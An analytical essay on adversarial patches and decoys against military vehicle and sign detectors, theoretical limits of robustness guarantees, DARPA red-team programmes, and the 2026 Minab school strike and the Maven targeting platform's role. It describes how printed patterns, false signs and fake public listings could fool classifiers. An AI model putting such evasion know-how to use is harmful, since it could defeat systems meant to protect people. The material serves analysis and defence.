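A fall in confidence does not always hide a car. If a detector starts at 0.9 and reports anything above 0.5, a 49 percent reduction lowers the score to just below the threshold, but a 25 percent reduction leaves it well above. The outdoor test also had no random pattern for comparison. In simulation, random patterns had reduced confidence by 22 to 51 percent, so part of the outdoor effect may have come from covering the roof or the ground. The researchers tested outdoors only in sun and shade, and simulated the snow, rain and fog.

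Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found the same reversal between strips and roof sheets, but only their simulations are new. Their outdoor table repeats the measurements from 2021, so the paper is not a second outdoor success.

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the other large outdoor test, in which the attack failed. A drone filmed a Jeep at a desert site in California, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres), in bright sun and dust. The researchers attached printed patterns about 1.2 metres square to the Jeep's roof and laid others along its route. Across 22 videos, they found no frame in which a pattern had worked.

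The same patterns had been very effective in digital images. On one detector, the pattern cut recall (the detection rate) from 0.62 to 0.01, while a meaningless pattern of the same size cut it to 0.38. The researchers also confirmed that a pattern worked when they inserted it digitally into the desert footage, and that the printed sheets caused false detections when photographed close up. They suspected scale was the main problem. In one digital example, shrinking the pattern by about a tenth removed its effect.

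Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, tested decals on die-cast model vehicles photographed at matching scale, and none succeeded. They gave an upper limit of 13.3 percent for the true success rate, which corresponds to 21 trials at the usual 95 percent confidence. The success rate in simulation was 12.1 percent. If the real rate were the same, 21 trials would still produce no successes about 7 percent of the time, so the test can't show that the decals work worse in reality than in simulation.

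| Test | Scenes and distance | Effect in simulation | Effect of the printed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars, 2021 | Street from 40 m, car park from 60 m | Confidence down 71–88% | Confidence down 25–80% |
| One Jeep, 2022 | One desert site, mostly from 120 m | Recall down from 0.62 to 0.01 on one detector | None in 22 videos |
| Die-cast models, 2026 | Scaled photographs | 12.1% success | No success; true rate up to 13.3% |

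The outdoor results may have differed because the 2021 researchers designed their patterns for the particular street and car park, knew everything about the detector, and filmed from a lower height. Hartnett and colleagues also had a small budget, tried only one type of attack, and did little to prepare for changes in scale. They suspected that a better-funded attacker would also struggle, but called this a conjecture. The tests show that such attacks are fragile, but none used a fielded military system, so they don't establish how well a determined army could make the attacks work.

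An attack's success also depends on the target network. In the simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, the same decal design defeated one network on 77 percent of the vehicles that network had previously found, and another on less than 2 percent. A plain decal of the same size defeated the first network 17 percent of the time. An attacker who doesn't know which network the enemy uses can't tell which result to expect.

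Military researchers also face the gap between digital and physical tests. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), presented at a military communications conference, describes camouflage that reduced a person detector's score from 0.70 to 0.26 on computer-generated people. Changing the colours largely removed the effect, which suggests that fading or poorly matched dye might weaken it. The researchers left physical tests for later.

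### Commercial cars and repeated looks

Attacks on road-sign recognition have a longer record outside the laboratory. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's system in real driving. A larger study of commercial systems, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), found that existing attacks worked every time against certain functions, but overall succeeded much less often than expected from academic tests.

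One probable reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory after recognising it. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack has to work throughout the car's approach. If an attack worked on 90 percent of camera frames and the frames were independent, it would hide the sign in 20 frames in a row only 12 percent of the time. Successive frames are similar, so the real figure would probably be higher.

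Memory makes the opposite attack easier. A false sign that is detected as real in only 10 percent of frames has an 88 percent chance of being detected at least once in 20 frames. A military track that keeps the first identity assigned to it would likewise make a recognised tank harder to hide, but one misidentified frame could leave a civilian truck marked as a target for as long as the track lasts.

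Classifiers are still vulnerable to enemies even if printed patterns mostly fail outdoors. Hartnett and colleagues noted that ordinary camouflage and decoys are simpler, and that an adversarial pattern is of practical interest only if it works at least as well as these methods. An army can cover a tank with a net without knowing anything about the enemy's software.

### A bound on the error after a shift

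Theorists have tried to work out how badly a classifier can do in new conditions without listing every possible change. The best-known result comes from Ben-David and colleagues' *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). For a classifier *h* that engineers built under one set of conditions (the source) and use under another (the target),

target error ≤ source error + *D* + *λ*.

The divergence *D* measures how much the source and target conditions differ for classifiers of the same type. It is the largest difference, across all pairs of such classifiers, between how often the two disagree in the source and how often they disagree in the target. The last term, *λ*, is the best joint error, the lowest total of source and target errors that any single classifier of this type could achieve.

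The proof takes three steps. Let *h*\* be the classifier with the best joint error.

1. In the target, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree.
2. They disagree in the target at most *D* more often than in the source.
3. In the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

Adding these up gives the source error of *h*, plus *D*, plus the two errors of *h*\*, which together make *λ*.

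If the source error is 1 percent, *D* is 20 percent and *λ* is 2 percent, the target error can't exceed 23 percent. A laboratory score measures neither *D* nor *λ*, but once the target error is known, the bound gives a minimum for their sum. When Shaya's radar network moved to new scenes, its error rose from 3.2 to 77.2 percent, so *D* and *λ* must have added up to at least 74 percentage points.

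For an ordinary shift, engineers can estimate *D* from unlabeled images of the new conditions, though they need some labels to estimate *λ*. Against an adversary, they can't collect the images in advance, because the enemy has not yet decided what to do and may base the decision on the finished classifier. Images from last month's fighting only measure *D* for the deception used then. To get a bound before the enemy acts, engineers would have to use the largest *D* that anything the enemy might do could produce. Without a reliable limit on what the enemy might do, *D* can approach 100 percent, and the bound then allows any error rate.

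An enemy can also increase *λ*. If decoys look exactly like real tanks to the sensor and are equally common, every classifier will misidentify half of all the tanks and decoys combined, however much data it has. When the bound is large, engineers cannot promise that a classifier will work, although it still might.

### Why conformal prediction needs exchangeable data

Conformal prediction is a more practical method that attaches a guarantee to almost any classifier. Instead of one label, it gives a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. For combat identification, the set might be "friendly", "hostile" or both, and a set with both labels is in effect an "unknown". It works as follows:

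1. Engineers hold back some labelled examples, say 99, and give each a score for how badly its correct label fits the classifier's output.
2. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as a threshold.
3. For a new object, they include every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

The guarantee depends on the data being exchangeable, meaning that the 99 examples and the new object were equally likely to arrive in any order. If so, the new object's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that case the set contains the correct label. The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, although a poor one will often produce sets with both labels.

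The argument fails when an enemy chooses the new object, because the object is then not a random draw from the same source as the 99 examples. If the enemy picks vehicles whose correct label fits worse than it did for any of those examples, the new score ranks last every time, and the set never contains the correct label. A larger calibration sample doesn't help, because the enemy still chooses the new object.

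Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee holds only on average over all objects. If one object in 100 is hostile, a system could leave the correct label out of the set for every hostile object and still reach 90 percent overall by including it for 91 percent of the others. Engineers can prevent this by calibrating each class separately, if they have enough examples of enemy vehicles.

Researchers have extended the method to some kinds of shift. Engineers can reweight the examples if they know how much more common each kind of object has become, or raise the threshold to allow for changes within a numerical limit. A third extension adjusts the threshold after each mistake, which requires someone to report the correct label soon afterwards. These extensions replace exchangeability with information about the new conditions, which an enemy will try to keep secret.

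### What the Pentagon asks of its testers

In 2019 DARPA announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme. It aimed to develop a theory of defensible machine learning, defences against broad classes of attack, and a testbed for judging those defences in realistic scenarios. The programme targeted broad classes because existing defences worked only against the attacks their designers had in mind. By 2024 DARPA was handing GARD's tools over to the Pentagon's office for artificial intelligence.

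Its successor in this area, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), attacks whole systems. When DARPA introduced SABER in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), it acknowledged that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratory conditions, where they had complete control over the data. According to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*, SABER is to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to test autonomous air and ground systems that could enter service within one to three years.

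The test systems are a ground vehicle with colour cameras and a laser scanner, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* on SABER (2025), DARPA told applicants that the red team would have to consider effects on several sensors. DARPA also plans to vary how much information the attackers get about the systems, to find out how much it matters. Both choices address weaknesses in the printed-pattern experiments, which attacked a single camera and usually assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the software.

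In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for the defence company BAE Systems. DARPA does not appear to have published any SABER test results. Even if a red team tried 60 attacks and none worked, the rule of three would suggest a success rate below 5 percent only for attacks drawn at random from the same source as the red team's, and an enemy's next attack is not drawn that way.

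The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic testing to provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as expected against adaptive adversaries who use realistic and practicable countermeasures. This is the right standard for combat identification, and it is much more demanding than robust accuracy on a benchmark. But the directive sets no pass mark, and testers have to decide which countermeasures are practicable. A tester who had read only the desert experiment might leave out printed patterns, while one who had read only the simulations might spend the whole budget on printed patterns and leave out nets.

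The directive's text may change soon or may already have changed. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for clearer definitions. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved its own rules, though a panel's approval does not make them law.

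## The Minab school strike of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military was attacking a Revolutionary Guard naval base next door, and its target records still listed the school as part of that base. Robustness tests measure whether a recogniser can be fooled, but nobody at Minab was trying to deceive anyone. The strike could have happened even if every recogniser involved had scored perfectly in testing.

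### The strike and the death toll

The fullest reconstruction is the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and the school's staff phoned parents to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close. Pupils were still waiting for their parents when the missiles hit. Amnesty International (2026) found direct hits on the school and on 12 other structures in the neighbouring Guard compound. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian casualties, reported that at least two missiles hit the school and the pharmacy beside it.

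Iranian state media reported about 150 deaths the next day and 168 soon afterwards, the figure Amnesty used. Michigan Public (2026) carried an NPR report of at least 165 deaths, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cited a toll of 175 from the Iranian authorities. Airwars later spent months matching names to public records. It identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and put the full toll between 157 and 168. A United Nations mission also reported 157 deaths.

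CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, by Cohen, gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults, which it attributed to state media. This looks like a mix-up between the total and the number of children. According to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), the Iranian judiciary reported at least 110 pupils dead in early March, though its figures for boys and girls add up to 120, and the authorities then published pictures of 119 children. Airwars' range is the best supported because it is based on victims' names.

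The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. President Trump said in the summer that he did not think the United States had done it. A general from outside Central Command reportedly submitted the investigation's findings in April. Members of Congress demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not published them by late October, so most of what follows depends on anonymous officials.

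### How the record went out of date

The best evidence on the site's history comes from satellite images, and the best on the military's records comes from leaks to CNN and the Los Angeles Times. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026) summarises the CNN report, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises the other. Together they give this sequence:

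- 2013: The school building and the Guard base stand in one compound.
- By 2016: A wall separates them, and the school has its own entrance.
- 2019: An intelligence analyst notes the change in a digital tool that has no link to the official target database.
- December 2025: A satellite image shows dozens of children playing in the schoolyard.
- Early 2026: Analysts rush to update thousands of target records before the war. They put moving targets and immediate threats first and don't reach the base's record, which is more than ten years old.

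According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody updated the database. A US official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the targets did not know the building was a school.

The main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and government auditors criticised long-standing faults in the system in 2020. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs both, had paid more attention to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than to Iran's navy. A small naval base could therefore go a long time without anyone rechecking its entry.

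The blog post *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* suggests how one entry came to cover a school. It assumes that the whole compound had a single reference number. If so, the wall divided the site in two without changing the database. This is a guess, but it fits the official's account.

Old pictures do not fully explain the strike. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, when the wall had been standing for at least three years. The military's pictures therefore probably showed the wall, but a wall inside a base is not suspicious by itself. A reviewer would have had to compare the picture with an older one or know about the school from another source. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, notes that an internet search could have revealed the school, and that Reuters found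 it in Iranian business listings.

### Warnings that commanders bypassed

The databases did show that the information was old. CNN's sources said that users got automated warnings to recheck out-of-date records, and that only a senior officer could approve a target for the strike list. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" because they were in a hurry to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were part of the software staff used to develop targets.

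This differs from the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, in which the Army had never told the crews that their software confused aircraft with missiles. The commanders in 2026 had a warning about the relevant weakness, the age of the record, but it did not show whether the site had changed. If many records were ten years old, the same alert would have appeared beside many genuine bases, and people tend to stop reading warnings they see often. No published account gives the number of alerts.

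The military had some reason to hurry, since the first strikes of a war can catch an enemy before its people and boats disperse. But looking at one recent picture takes minutes, and the December image existed. Target vetting, a separate and optional process, checks the intelligence behind a target. It remains unclear whether anyone requested it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

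Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that targeters commonly use outdated imagery, but that an image is only a starting point. He called the strike a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards".

### Why an old label looks certain

The label "naval base" no longer applied to the school, much as "enemy" no longer applied to some Soviet-built tanks in 1991. The school's new use had left visible signs, but nobody connected them with the record.

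Suppose that a share *c* of the sites in a database changes use each year, and that nobody updates the records. The share still correct after *t* years is (1 − *c*)ᵗ. The table shows how many of 1,000 records would then be wrong. (The Decoder reports that about 1,000 is the number of targets that AI suggested on the first day.)

| Share of sites that change use each year | Wrong after 1 year | Wrong after 5 years | Wrong after 10 years |
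|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 25 | 49 |
| 1% | 10 | 49 | 96 |

The rates are invented, and most sites that change use do not become schools. But even at the lowest rate, a ten-year-old list of 1,000 targets contains about ten errors. The database entries for those ten sites have not changed since they were correct. Software that takes an entry as fact will treat the site as certainly military, and image recognition can change that only if someone compares the image with the entry.

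A target list, a planner's map and a software recommendation count as one source if they all rely on the same record for the label "naval base", so a recent picture of the site adds a second. Suppose the record is old enough that there is a 1 percent chance the site is now a school, and that a yard full of children is 100 times as likely at a school as at a base. By Bayes' rule, a picture showing children in the yard raises that chance to about 50 percent, which is too high for any commander to defend a strike.

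A laboratory test would miss the error if testers took their answer key from the official database, as it would with decoys recorded as tanks. The testers would score "naval base" as the correct label for the Minab school and "school" as a mistake.

### What part AI played

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, radar data, intelligence reports and target lists in one program that staff use to plan strikes. According to Albergotti, it can suggest targets, rank them and recommend munitions, and language models such as Anthropic's Claude summarise documents for it. Image recognition is only one component, and its published accuracy in 2024 was about 60 percent. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets in Iran. In remarks carried by DefenseScoop,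 Cooper said that AI tools did in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decisions.

The first accounts after the strike mostly cleared the software. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause. A week later, former military officials told Albergotti that the fault lay with the people who gather intelligence and build target lists over decades. They said a fixed base would have been on such a list long before the war, and that AI mainly helps find unknown or moving targets. They also said that reviewers who notice an anomaly can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new images for changes. That check might have helped, but it's unclear whether anyone asked for it.

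Bloomberg's investigation in September attributed a larger role to AI. Citing officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review, it reported that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. That list appears in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), an article in a partisan newsletter whose headline mentions only AI, one of the four causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In October David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said he believed AI had helped with the targeting but a person had made the final decision. EconoTimes described AI's role as unresolved while the inquiry remains unpublished.

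These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. If Maven's list included the old record, Maven could have recommended the school while working correctly, and the officials who blamed stale data would also be right. No account published so far describes image recognition software misreading the building.

It is unclear whether people would have checked the site more carefully without Maven. The main reason to think they would have is the speed at which they worked with it. Twenty reviewers checking 1,000 targets in a ten-hour day would have 12 minutes for each. Reviewers can also assume that someone has already checked a recommendation from a platform that holds so much intelligence, though the platform may only have repeated the record. But people had reviewed the record several times before the war, when nobody was working at Maven's pace, and left it unchanged. The best evidence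 would be the unpublished interviews with the staff involved.

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the original mistake because it can take in far more information than human analysts. That is plausible for a system instructed to search business listings and compare images, but ranking targets from a list doesn't require either step.

### Data, software and staff

Each group involved can blame another. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis, traces the error to outdated target coding at the DIA. When Bloomberg asked about the database's faults, a DIA spokesperson did not address them and described its analysts' work as thorough. A company that supplies a planning platform can fairly argue that it does not maintain the military's records. But if its product recommends targets, users need to see how old the supporting evidence is. It isn't publicly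 known whether Maven displayed the warnings that were in the databases.

The commanders have the weakest excuse. They could not have known about an analyst's note in an unconnected tool, but if CNN's sources are right, they knew the records were old. Human Rights Watch pointed to the duty to take all feasible precautions to verify a target. Buying better software does not transfer that duty to the supplier. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven and has reason to want military AI to succeed, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

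Staffing cuts had also removed people who might have caught the error. In 2022, Congress had directed the Pentagon to create a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and the Pentagon's strategy that year called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration ended that programme in 2025. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reported that the centre lost about 90 percent of its workforce. Central Command's team of civilian-casualty specialists went from ten people to one before the war.

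Bryant, who had worked at the centre, told Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on the no-strike lists, which record schools, hospitals and other protected sites. If the school had been on one, planners should have removed it from the targets. Bryant has an obvious interest in defending his old office, but he also admitted that the lists were known to be out of date while he was there. The wrong record was about ten years old and had gone uncorrected even when the centre had more staff, so the cuts did not create the error, but they made it less likely that anyone would find it in time.

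### Whether Central Command's changes address the cause

Bloomberg reported in September that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the Maven platform since the strike. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises that report, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command has added more public information to its targeting process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

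An automated comparison with public listings would have had a good chance of flagging the Minab school, because the listings contradicted the record. This is probably the most useful change, since it adds evidence from outside the old database. It would help less with a site whose change of use left no public trace, such as a barracks where displaced families have taken shelter.

Even after the changes, Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so a flag raised in Maven may help one planner while the old entry remains for the next planner or for someone using another program. The analyst's 2019 note failed in the same way. Central Command will have a better place to write such notes, but it may still lose them unless each flag leads to a correction in MIDB or MARS.

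More flags also don't help if commanders can bypass them. The stricter refresh rules are meant to deal with this, but their details are not public, including the important one of whether an officer in a hurry can still waive them. Another alert might not have stopped this strike, but a rule that kept a target off the list until someone had looked at a recent image would have.

Someone also has to examine what the software finds. If Maven flagged 50 of 1,000 targets and each flag took two hours to resolve, ten specialists could finish in one ten-hour day, while one specialist would need ten. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reported in July that Central Command was using AI in place of the staff it had lost. There is little evidence yet that this protects civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven's early use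 in Somalia had reduced civilian harm, although the software has changed considerably since then.

Iran did nothing to cause the mistake at Minab, but an enemy could exploit a fix that checks targets against public listings. If a listing can take a building off the target list, a military could list a headquarters as a school to protect it. Analysts would then have to work out which listings are genuine, and if they came to distrust them all, the check would no longer help prevent mistakes like the one at Minab.
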